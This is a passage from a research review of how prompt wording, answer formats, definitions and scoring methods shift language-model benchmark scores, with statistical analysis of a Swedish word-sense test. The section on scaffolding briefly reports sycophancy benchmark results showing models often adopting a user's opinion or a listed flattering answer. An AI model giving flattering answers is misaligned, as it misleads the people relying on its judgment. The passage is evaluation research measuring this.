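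Several experiments suggest that models use definitions more when the category names are uninformative. He and colleagues replaced the PLOVER names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and the models reached a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the short definitions, not far below their accuracy of 61.2% with the real names. Some original names remained elsewhere in the prompt, which may have helped or hindered the models. Mishra and colleagues tested neutral names on CCC after two definitions had been swapped, while the labelled examples still followed the old pairing. Neutral names raised agreement with the new pairing from 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral and from 0.28 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B. On BFRS, they raised it by only about 0.03.

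The clearest evidence comes from *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026), which studied small open models that, like Jev, assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. On ordinary tasks, deleting all the definitions changed the accuracy of one model, LAYA-TD, by less than a percentage point. Yet the definitions were informative, because the model still got 79.7% right using them when the names were just "A" and "B".

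Azizi and colleagues then built a test in which only the definitions contained the rule for handling a customer's request. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to "A" and "B" raised accuracy by 15.1 points, even though the original names were appropriate. Renaming did not affect a model called VON, because one line of its code makes it read only the definition of each option, while the LAYA models read the name followed by the definition. When the researchers made VON read the names as well, its accuracy on options whose names contradicted their definitions fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

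Descriptions probably matter more in word sense tests than in tasks with named categories, though no study has compared the two directly. Without a description, a model can only guess what "1" and "2" stand for. Always choosing the first sense scores 49.5% on the Swedish test, so at least 36 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 85.5% depended on having some description of the senses. By contrast, the models that classified BFRS reports got most of their final score from the category names alone.

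The inference concerns descriptions in general, and does not imply that moving from related words to definitions must improve accuracy more than moving from names to definitions. Johansson's neighbour lists were already descriptions, and the first word of each list, such as "open" or "start" for the two senses of *öppna*, partly serves as a name. The Swedish prompts never put that word beside the definition. An evaluator who added it as a heading to make the options easier to read might bring back the competition between name and definition that numbered options avoid.

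## Changes of format that add no information

Replacing option numbers with letters, or a colon with a dash, adds no information about the options but can still change a model's score. The size of such changes is a useful baseline for judging the effect of definitions. If a new separator changed scores by as much as the 7.5 points Johansson found with definitions, that result might have little to do with what the definitions mean.

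### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurement in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their program, FormatSpread, varies a prompt's layout by changing the separators, spacing, capital letters in headings and numbering of options, but keeps the wording. They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and ran them on Llama 2 and Falcon models with one or five worked examples in the prompt. They define the spread as accuracy with the best layout minus accuracy with the worst.

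The median spread was 7.5 points, which happens to equal the mean gain from definitions. Some tasks had spreads of more than 70 points. In a task about types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, writing the headings in lower case instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%.

The two figures of 7.5 measure different things. A spread is the gap between the best and worst of ten layouts, whereas Johansson compared two prompts that he had not selected for their scores. If layout scores follow a bell curve, the spread is on average about 2.7 times the gap between two layouts picked at random. A median spread of 7.5 points would then correspond to a typical gap of about 3 points between two layouts.

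GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also one of Johansson's ten models, had a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst of 320 layouts across 53 tasks. Its gain from definitions in Swedish was larger, at 8.5 points. But the spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks, and 56.2 points on one.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order, also by at least two points. Averaging over several models should therefore partly cancel out arbitrary layout effects.

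### Preferences for letters and positions

Two other studies from 2023 changed only where the correct answer appeared. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to the same position.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
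|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B favoured A and the Falcon model favoured D. To test whether such biases were towards a letter or a position in the list, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that "B" could stand beside any option. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the imbalance hardly changed. It almost disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, so the bias was evidently towards certain letters. Other models kept some bias towards certain positions, with no regular pattern.

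Changing the option markers had much less effect than moving every correct answer to one letter, which is an extreme test. When Zheng and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports accuracy gaps of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst option orders for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka knew the answers and chose these orders separately for each question. GPT-4's gap of 53 points on abstract algebra therefore means that, for about half the questions, it was right with some order and wrong with another. No evaluator who applied one order to the whole test would see a difference of that size, although the figures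 are often quoted as if shuffling the options could move a benchmark score that far.

They attribute this to a model choosing by position when it is uncertain which of two or three plausible options is correct. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes in over 94% of the cases where the order of the options had mattered. One such question is what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and the leading options are "overpriced" and "expensive".

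If this is right, option order should matter more when the descriptions are vague. Related words such as "break, decant" and "start, activity" give a model less basis for choosing than full definitions do, so some of the gain from definitions may come from models relying less on position. The better information would still be the cause of that gain. Johansson reports only one score per prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

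Newer models still change many answers when the order of the options changes. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer in at least one rotation on 20.3% of MMLU questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.5%, Qwen 2.5 7B on 31.2% and Llama 3.1 8B on 54.7%. On the easier ARC-Challenge questions, the rates ranged from 6.1% to 30.0%.

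Yet accuracy barely depended on position for some of these models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was only 0.4 points. The changes in individual answers went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, much as they did when He and colleagues reversed their codebook.

### Were the answers wrong, or only misread?

Some of the sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues used two methods, one that checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer and one that checks which valid answer the model gives the highest probability. Single changes in layout moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases with the first method and 11% with the second.

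In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what earlier researchers took for a weakness in the models comes from how replies were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three with free answers. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions, the option markers and the way they asked for an answer. They scored the replies with the usual automatic methods: answer probabilities for multiple choice and text matching for most free answers. Another language model then judged whether each reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

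With probability scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of half a point can't be more than about 2.5 points apart. For the other six models, the standard deviation with the judge was between 0.5 and 2.0 points.

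Human annotators confirmed that the judge was reliable, but they also found some sensitivity to the template that was not due to scoring. They checked 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered by one model with all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, so on about a quarter, whether the model was right depended on the template. The consistent share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

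The rankings of models also became more stable. On GPQA Diamond, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same four open models. The headline figure after the change is 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models that were not in the original 0.15.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why probability scoring can be so unreliable. It compares ten bare prompts with ten that state the task and the possible answers. With the bare prompts, the probabilities of the valid answers were often between one in a hundred thousand and one in 10³¹, so the scoring program was choosing among continuations that the model would almost never produce. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points with bare prompts and by 2 to 3 points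 with clear instructions. Johansson's prompts describe the task and ask for a numbered answer, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how sensitive the Swedish scores might be to changes in the prompt.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 26 ways of running the same 3,679 questions on 12 open models, and it also found that the choice of scoring method had the largest effect. The models averaged about 75% with the standard set-up. The share of questions they got right in every variant fell to 60% across six option orders, 40% across four prompt formats and 31% when the comparison included probability scoring. These counts are strict, since one wrong answer in any variant excludes a question. The probability method also scores each option separately as a continuation of the question, which is a different task from choosing from a list. Parupudi did not separate wrong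 answers from unreadable ones, so some of the losses may be the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe.

Scoring doesn't fully explain the effect of format, though. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images, using 48 combinations of option markers and punctuation and rotating the options to control for order. On one benchmark, the best and worst combinations differed by 4.2 points for both GPT-5.2 mini and GPT-5.2 nano. Some older open models varied far more, and failures to follow the answer format did not explain this variation.

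Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the effect to tokens, the chunks into which a model divides text. Some models divide "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which they are supposed to answer with, never appears in the prompt. Several of these models did worse with formats that were divided this way. Gemma 3, which always keeps the letter as a separate token, varied least across formats.

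### Why scoring cannot explain a change in the options

Hua and colleagues used templates that keep the content of the task the same, so their objection covers changes to the instructions, the markers and the form of the reply. It doesn't cover replacing "break, decant" with a definition of opening a door, because the definition gives the model different information. A model may reasonably change its answer in response, and a better scoring program would not remove the difference.

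Misread answers could still make definitions look more helpful than they are if the weakest of Johansson's models followed the answer format less often with neighbour lists. But a number leaves much less to interpret than a free answer, and a model judge would be given the same wrong number as the program.

Larson and Leach's experiment on scanned documents is the best evidence that the content of definitions affects accuracy independently of the scoring method, because they scored both sets of definitions the same way and accuracy still differed.

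### Questions with and without a correct answer

Sensitivity also depends on the kind of question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about values and political opinions, using four families of open models. It measured consistency, the share of prompt variants that produce a model's most common answer to a question. This does not measure accuracy, because opinion questions have no correct answer.

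| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms in the wording | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Separators, spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option markers | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Across all the changes they tested, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's account of uncertainty, since a model that knows the answer is less likely to change it when the layout changes. Word sense tests have correct answers, so the figure for factual questions is the closer comparison.

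The figures for option order look too low. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted symbols back to the original letters, but not whether they did the same for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same option would seem to change its answer whenever that option moved. Hanna and Feng's least stable model gave the same answer throughout on 45% of MMLU questions, which would put its consistency at 0.59 or more. The rest of the table doesn't have this problem.

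### When the options disappear

Removing the answer options takes away information as well as changing the format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how this can happen without the evaluator noticing. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside scaffolds, which are programs that divide the work among several calls to a model. In the "map-reduce" scaffold, the model split a question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a last call, which received the full question, combined the results. The calls that answered the parts hardly ever received the answer options.

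The average safety score fell from 75.9% to 68.6% with map-reduce, while two scaffolds that kept the question whole each lowered it by less than a point. Gringras then put the options back into the middle calls for five models and 200 questions. Together, the models gave 854 acceptable answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss, though the new prompts also included an instruction to consider them. It made no difference for Llama 4 Maverick.

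In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without options.

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Here the safety scores were higher without the options, and only the MMLU score clearly fell. Part of each gap may come from scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. But a list of options can itself raise or lower a score. It includes the correct answer to an exam question, which a model may recognise without being able to produce it, and the flattering answer to a sycophancy question, which the model may be more likely to give when it is listed.

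The list of options also shows which distinctions matter, as it did when Zhou and colleagues gave models the senses of a word. Removing options is therefore a change of content, like adding definitions, so the 7.3-point loss from map-reduce shouldn't be used to measure how much punctuation matters.

### Format effects beside the definition gain

The table compares changes that leave the content of the options alone with the Swedish definition gain.

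| Study | What changed | Measure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout, Llama 2 and Falcon | Best minus worst of 10, median over tasks | 7.5 |
| Sclar and colleagues | Layout, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Best minus worst of 320, median over tasks | 6.4 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Markers and punctuation, GPT-5.2 mini | Best minus worst of 48 | 4.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Letters to numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | Difference between two prompts | 1.4 |
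| Hua and colleagues | Instructions and markers, Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge | Standard deviation over 12 templates | 1.0 |
| Johansson | Related words to definitions, ten models | Mean difference between two prompts | 7.5 |

With clear instructions and sound scoring, most models' scores seem to differ by about 1 to 3 points between two arbitrary formats. The gain from definitions is several times as large. This comparison is rough, because most of these studies used exam or science questions in English, and nobody has measured how much scores vary with layout on the Swedish test. The nearest equivalent is the English word sense test by Meconi and colleagues, where most template changes also had very little effect on GPT-4o's score.

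Definitions raised the scores of all ten models, whereas layout changes help some models and hurt others. This difference in direction is at least as informative as the size of the changes. The evidence for any single model is weaker, because changing the separator could easily shift scores by more than Gemini 1.5 Pro's small gain or Claude's narrow lead over GPT-4o.

Asking for an explanation may raise accuracy in most models, and averaging over models would not remove an effect that most of them share. When Hanna and Feng told models to reason before answering, accuracy on MMLU rose by 7.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 6.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The possibility that only Johansson's definition prompt asked for an explanation is therefore a more serious problem than any difference in layout.

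## How the effect varies with model size and generation

Definitions raised the scores of all ten models in Johansson's Swedish test by 0.7 to 15.9 points, and the weakest models gained the most. The three with the lowest scores on neighbour lists (Llama 3 8B, Command R+ and GPT-3.5 Turbo) gained 11.3 points on average, and the other seven gained 5.9. There is only weak evidence, however, that descriptions matter mainly for small or old models and that the effect will disappear as models improve. The trend depends on the scale used to measure the gain, and on some other tasks a small model gained nothing from definitions while larger ones did.

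### Points gained and errors removed

A 10-point gain removes about a sixth of a model's errors when accuracy rises from 36% to 46%, but half of them when it rises from 80% to 90%. The share of errors removed is the gain from definitions divided by the error rate with neighbour lists.

Switching from neighbour lists to definitions gives Llama 3 8B about twice as many extra correct answers as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it removes a larger share of Claude's errors. At the accuracies Johansson reports, on a test of 1,000 sentences spread evenly over the 37 words, Llama's errors would fall from 637 to 478, a drop of 159, or 25%. Claude's would fall from 222 to 145, a drop of 77, or 35%.

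The table adds a third scale, the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Definitions raise Claude's odds from 3.5 to 5.9, a factor of 1.68.

| Model | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.9 | 25% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.8 | 23% | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.0 | 33% | 1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 16% | 1.41 |
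| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0 | 24% | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1 | 16% | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 27% | 1.48 |
| Command R+ | 9.6 | 17% | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 35% | 1.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.7 | 3% | 1.04 |

The trend is slightly reversed when the effect is measured as the share of errors removed, which averages 19% for the three weakest models and 23% for the other seven. On the odds scale, the three weakest models have a higher average only because of Llama 3 8B. Without it, the other two average 1.44, nearly the same as the 1.43 average for the seven stronger models.

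Which scale to use depends on the question. The gain in points shows how far a published score might understate a model's accuracy, which matters most for weak models. The share of errors is more useful for judging how many of a model's mistakes better descriptions would remove, and on that scale the strongest models have as much to gain as the weak ones.

### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect, where a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve, can't alone explain why the strong models gained less. The ceiling in the Swedish test is 99.2%, and the highest score with neighbour lists was GPT-4o's 79.2%. That left GPT-4o 20 points of room, more than Llama 3 8B gained.

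The practical ceiling is probably lower, since some of the remaining sentences depend on distinctions that the definitions don't convey. The BERT classifier reached 93.1%. If that is the ceiling, definitions closed half of the gap between Claude's neighbour-list score and the ceiling (7.7 of 15.3 points), but only 28% of the gap for Llama 3 8B (15.9 of 56.8).

Llama 3 8B has the opposite problem, a floor effect. It scores 36.3% with neighbour lists, barely above the 34.9% expected from random guessing. Four random words per sense would probably have given about the same score, so its gain from switching to definitions measures how well it can use definitions and is very little evidence of how bad the lists are.

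A simple correction for guessing makes the difference clearer. If a model either recognises the right sense or guesses blindly, the share of sentences on which it recognises the sense is its score minus 34.9, divided by 65.1.

| Model | Recognised with neighbour lists | Recognised with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 78% |

On this reading, Llama 3 8B could do almost none of the task until it was given definitions, while Claude could do most of it without them. But the assumption is crude, because answers of 0 and badly formatted replies can push a score below chance.

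### Comparisons within a family

Comparisons within a family are a little more reliable, because models from the same developer tend to have more in common. The cleanest comparison is between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which Meta released together. The 8B model gained 9.1 points more, but the two models eliminated nearly equal shares of their errors (25% and 23%). Llama 3.1 405B, from a later release, gained more than the 70B model on all three scales. The gain in points therefore falls and then rises as the models get larger.

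Whether the effect shrank or grew across generations of OpenAI's models depends on the measure. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, the gain in points fell from 8.5 to 6.0 to 5.7, while the share of errors removed rose from 16% to 24% to 27%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, gained less than GPT-4o on every measure, the reverse of the pattern in the two Llama 3 models. The four OpenAI gains in points lie within 3.4 points of one another, so their order may well be due to chance.

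The models that gained the most from definitions had mostly done badly with neighbour lists, and not all of them were small. Command R+, which had the second-largest gain in points, has more parameters than Llama 3 70B, but with definitions it scored only about the same as Llama 3 8B.

### Tasks where small models gained nothing

On the scanned documents that Larson and Leach studied, definitions fitted to the collection added about 6 points for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, but Mistral 7B lost 2.4. Results were similar for the party programmes in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, when both prompts covered all 49 categories. Only Llama 3.3 70B clearly gained from the codebook, while the 95% interval for Mistral 7B's change in weighted F1 runs from -0.034 to +0.019. On the separate development texts, the changes were -0.017 for Mistral and +0.016 for Llama, neither clearly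 different from zero. Llama's change was more favourable than Mistral's on both sets of texts, but this difference between the models is not firmly established.

These results seem opposite to the Swedish ones, possibly because they involve a different ability. A model given a neighbour list has to infer the meaning from related words. A definition states the meaning but gives the model a longer text to apply. The Swedish prompts give the model little to apply, because the words have only about three senses on average. The document prompt has 16 definitions followed by a whole page of text, and the party-programme codebook has 49 entries. Definitions may therefore help a small model a lot when its main difficulty is inferring meanings, but not help, or even hurt, when its main difficulty is keeping track of many rules.

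Sometimes definitions don't fit in a model's input. Mohammadi and colleagues note that their version of Phi-3, a small model, could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so adding definitions to a long document would mean cutting something.

But length can't be the whole explanation. Of the four small models to which He and colleagues gave 15 short definitions, Mistral 7B gained the most, and on the Pakistani violence reports it gained nearly as much from the codebook as Llama 3.3 70B did. Mistral 7B has gained a lot, gained nothing or lost accuracy, depending on the task. Its size can't explain that variation, so the task and the quality of the definitions must matter a great deal.

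The pattern even reverses when the prompt already contains labelled examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* also measured what the codebook adds to a prompt with category names and the most similar training texts:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Party programmes (Manifesto) | +0.022 | -0.031 |
| US protests (CCC) | -0.026 | -0.051 |
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | +0.017 | -0.002 |

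Here the smaller model benefited more from the codebook on all three datasets. The examples may already have given Llama most of the useful information, so that the codebook mainly made the prompt longer. Part of Llama's loss came from answers that weren't valid category names. When the researchers restricted its output to valid names, its scores with the codebook and examples rose by 0.029 on the protest reports and 0.010 on the party programmes.

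A larger model is not clearly better at following an unfamiliar definition. In the swap test, Llama 3 8B followed the definition more often than Llama 3.3 70B on the protest reports (28.0% against 24.5%) and the party programmes (7.0% against 0%), but less often on the Pakistani reports (18.0% against 24.5%). The samples are small, so only large differences are meaningful.

A model's generation may matter more than its size. The two small models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 coped with a list of 77 definitions, which the older and larger Mistral 7B had not done. But the prompts and definitions also differed, so this is only weak evidence.

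### Sensitivity to format in 50 open models

The largest comparison across model sizes and generations tested changes of format. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU in five layouts, which differed only in details such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS:" and "A." versus "A)".

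Most studies compare the answers a model gives with different layouts. Qin and colleagues looked at how the model reaches them:

1. They hide the words of a question and its options in every possible combination, and record how strongly the model favours the correct answer each time.
2. From these results they calculate how much each group of words contributes. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, "lay" and "eggs" form one such group.
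3. They repeat this with another layout and compare the contributions.
4. For each group with a noticeable effect, they divide the difference between the two contributions by their average size, ignoring signs, and then average over groups, questions and pairs of layouts.

A score of 0 means the layout made no difference. The maximum is 2, which a group reaches when its contribution changes sign. In the example, the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the contribution of "not", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to -0.06.

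The table gives the ARC scores for five series of models trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Lower scores mean less sensitivity.

| Parameters | Llama 2 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 billion | – | 1.669 | 1.684 | 1.668 | – |
| 1 to 1.7 billion | – | 1.477 | 1.676 | 1.639 | 1.739 |
| 3 to 4 billion | – | – | 1.606 | 1.484 | – |
| 7 to 8 billion | 1.691 | 1.368 | 1.565 | 1.499 | 1.629 |
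| 13 to 14 billion | 1.541 | – | 1.454 | 1.425 | 1.631 |
| 32 billion | – | – | 1.430 | 1.406 | 1.623 |
| 70 to 72 billion | 1.433 | 1.304 | 1.268 | – | – |

Sensitivity falls as models get larger in the Llama 2, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 series. But OLMo 2 hardly changes between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 is slightly more sensitive at 8 billion than at 4 billion. Qin and colleagues conclude that sensitivity falls systematically with size within a series, but OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 don't fit that pattern.

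Newer generations are not consistently less sensitive. Among the Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 1.368 in Qwen 2 to 1.565 in Qwen 2.5, then fell to 1.499 in Qwen 3. Qwen 2 7B is less sensitive than Qwen 2.5 32B, a newer model more than four times its size.

Qin and colleagues also found that instruction training nearly always lowered sensitivity. Worked examples in the prompt lowered it too, with most of the benefit usually coming from the first example. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, were more sensitive than ordinary models. This makes model size harder to define. One Qwen 3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, and its score of 1.580 is worse than that of the ordinary 4-billion model.

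None of this predicts how much a model will gain from definitions. A good model's answers should not change when "A." becomes "A)", but they should respond to a definition that adds new information, so a model that is stable across formats could still gain a lot from definitions. The measure can also register large internal changes when the answer stays the same. Small models' accuracy is not necessarily much less stable. When a model judged the ARC-Challenge answers in the experiments by Hua and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy varied more between templates than that of any of the small open models, though its standard deviation fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 with a different judge.

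### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

No published comparison of neighbour lists with definitions appears to include a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) or any of the leading models of 2026. The Swedish gains may therefore not hold for the models people use now.

The closest evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason and which gained 6 points on scanned documents when given definitions rather than category names. Definitions can therefore still help a reasoning model, but this result doesn't compare them with related words. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) examines whether reasoning models apply written guidelines better than other models, on the grounds that applying complex rules to varied texts is a form of deduction. It also covers full guidelines rather than related words.

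Other work on reasoning models varies the instructions but not the answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives eight models questions from the American law school admission test in three ways: with no special instructions, with the role of an expert instructor and a prescribed method, and with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Tests this easy for the best models have a ceiling effect, because no prompt can improve a perfect score.

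Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step is a poor substitute for testing a reasoning model. Johansson's step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o. He and colleagues added a step-by-step instruction to their longest codebook, but their small models did no better than with the short definitions alone.

Reasoning will presumably reduce the accuracy gain from definitions without eliminating it. A model that reasons before answering should be able to work out what a few related words have in common, and would then need less help from a definition's wording. But reasoning can't reveal the annotators' conventions, so for the strongest models most of the remaining gain should come from definitions that state them.

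### Why size, generation and training data cannot be separated

Johansson's ten models differ in too many ways to separate the effects of size and generation. He gives parameter counts only for the three Llama models and Command R+, so readers can't plot the gain against size for the other six. Llama 3 8B and 70B are the only two models that share a generation and have known, different sizes, and the 8B model is the one at the floor. No two models have the same known size but different generations, so the effect of generation can't be isolated at all.

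The other studies also fail to separate the effects of model size and generation. Of the four models that Larson and Leach compared, Mistral 7B is the smallest and the only one from 2023, while the others date from 2025. Its loss of accuracy could therefore be due to its size or its age. Among the other three, larger models didn't always gain more, since gpt-oss-20b gained far more than the larger Qwen 3 32B.

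Johansson wanted to relate the Swedish scores to the amount of Swedish in each model's training data, but the developers had not published it. A model trained on little Swedish might gain more from definitions, because it cannot infer the intended meaning of an isolated word like *gift*, or it might gain less, because it processes abbreviated dictionary prose poorly. Larger and newer models have usually been trained on more text, and so probably more Swedish, which could account for an apparent effect of size.

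Running Johansson's two prompts on a whole model series would settle some of this. Qwen 2.5 has seven sizes in one generation, so testing them would show whether the gain changes steadily with size once a model scores well above chance. The OLMo models are a better choice for studying the effect of training data, because their developers publish the training text and researchers could count how much of it is Swedish.

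## What evaluators should report, and how to tell an effect from noise

However many models are tested with Johansson's two prompts, each pair of scores means little without a margin of error. Johansson reports none, and NIST, the US standards agency, has noted that other benchmark results omit error bars. However, the word-by-word results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with definitions are enough to calculate a margin of error.

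### The margin of error on a Swedish score

The standard error is the typical gap between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar sentences. For a word with accuracy p on n sentences, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Claude got 9 of the 13 sentences with *konst* (art) right, so the standard error for that word is 12.8 percentage points. For *gälla*, it got 113 of 148 right, so the standard error is 3.5 points.

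The standard error of the macro-average comes from adding up the squared errors of the 37 words, taking the square root and dividing by 37:

standard error = √(Σ p(1 − p)/n) / 37 = √0.152 / 37 = 0.0105

The standard error is 1.05 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 83.4% to 87.6%. The true standard error is slightly larger, because the formula assigns no error to the eight words on which Claude made no mistakes.

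Words with few sentences cause much of the uncertainty in the macro-average. *Konst*, *skjuta* (to shoot) and *ledning* together have 3% of the sentences but account for 31% of the variance (the square of the standard error). Because of this imbalance, the 1,366 sentences give a macro-average about as precise as 940 sentences spread evenly across the words would.

Claude's 0.6-point lead over GPT-4o may therefore be noise. GPT-4o's score should have about the same standard error as Claude's, so the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points if the two scores were independent. They aren't independent, because both models answered the same sentences, and comparing the answers sentence by sentence would reduce the error. Even then, the lead would be distinguishable from zero only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 1% of the sentences, which is very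 unlikely when each model gets about 15% wrong.

Claude's gain of 7.7 points from definitions is very unlikely to be noise. Johansson gives no word-by-word results for neighbour lists, but with these sentence counts the standard error of any macro-average is at most 1.6 points. Even at that maximum, the standard error of the gain would be 1.9 points, about a quarter of the gain itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of 0.7 points is well within the noise, and the true effect could easily be a gain of 3 points or a small loss.

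The differences between most of the other models may also be noise. The eight models other than Gemini and Llama 3 8B gained between 5.1 and 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Sampling error alone would produce about that much spread, so all eight may have benefited equally.

The same arithmetic shows how large a test needs to be. If one of two models is right and the other wrong on 10% of sentences, an evaluator would need about 22,000 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points. That is far more than Johansson's two test sets combined. For a 7.5-point gain, fewer than 300 sentences would be enough if definitions changed whether the model was right on 20% of them.

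### Other sentences or other words

The standard error of 1.05 points includes only the uncertainty from the choice of sentences, with the 37 words held fixed. To generalize to Swedish words as a whole, we also need to include the uncertainty from the choice of words. Claude's accuracy on individual words ranges from 44% for *ledning* to 100%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Dividing that by the square root of 37 gives a standard error of 2.25 points, which widens the 95% interval to roughly 81% to 90%.

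The definition gain probably remains distinguishable from zero after this change, although its error then depends on how much the gain varies from word to word. An average gain of 7.7 points would be indistinguishable from zero only if the gains for individual words had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Even the wider interval applies only to frequent words with several meanings, like those in the test.

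Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models compared in *New Report*, NIST's announcement of this work, differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

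If the sentences are fixed as well as the words, the only uncertainty left is whether the model would give the same answers again, which an evaluator can measure only by repeating the runs. How consistently models answer varies between tasks. In an analysis by Keller and colleagues, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, but they answered repeated questions more consistently when the questions were about a table than when they were about the validity of an argument.

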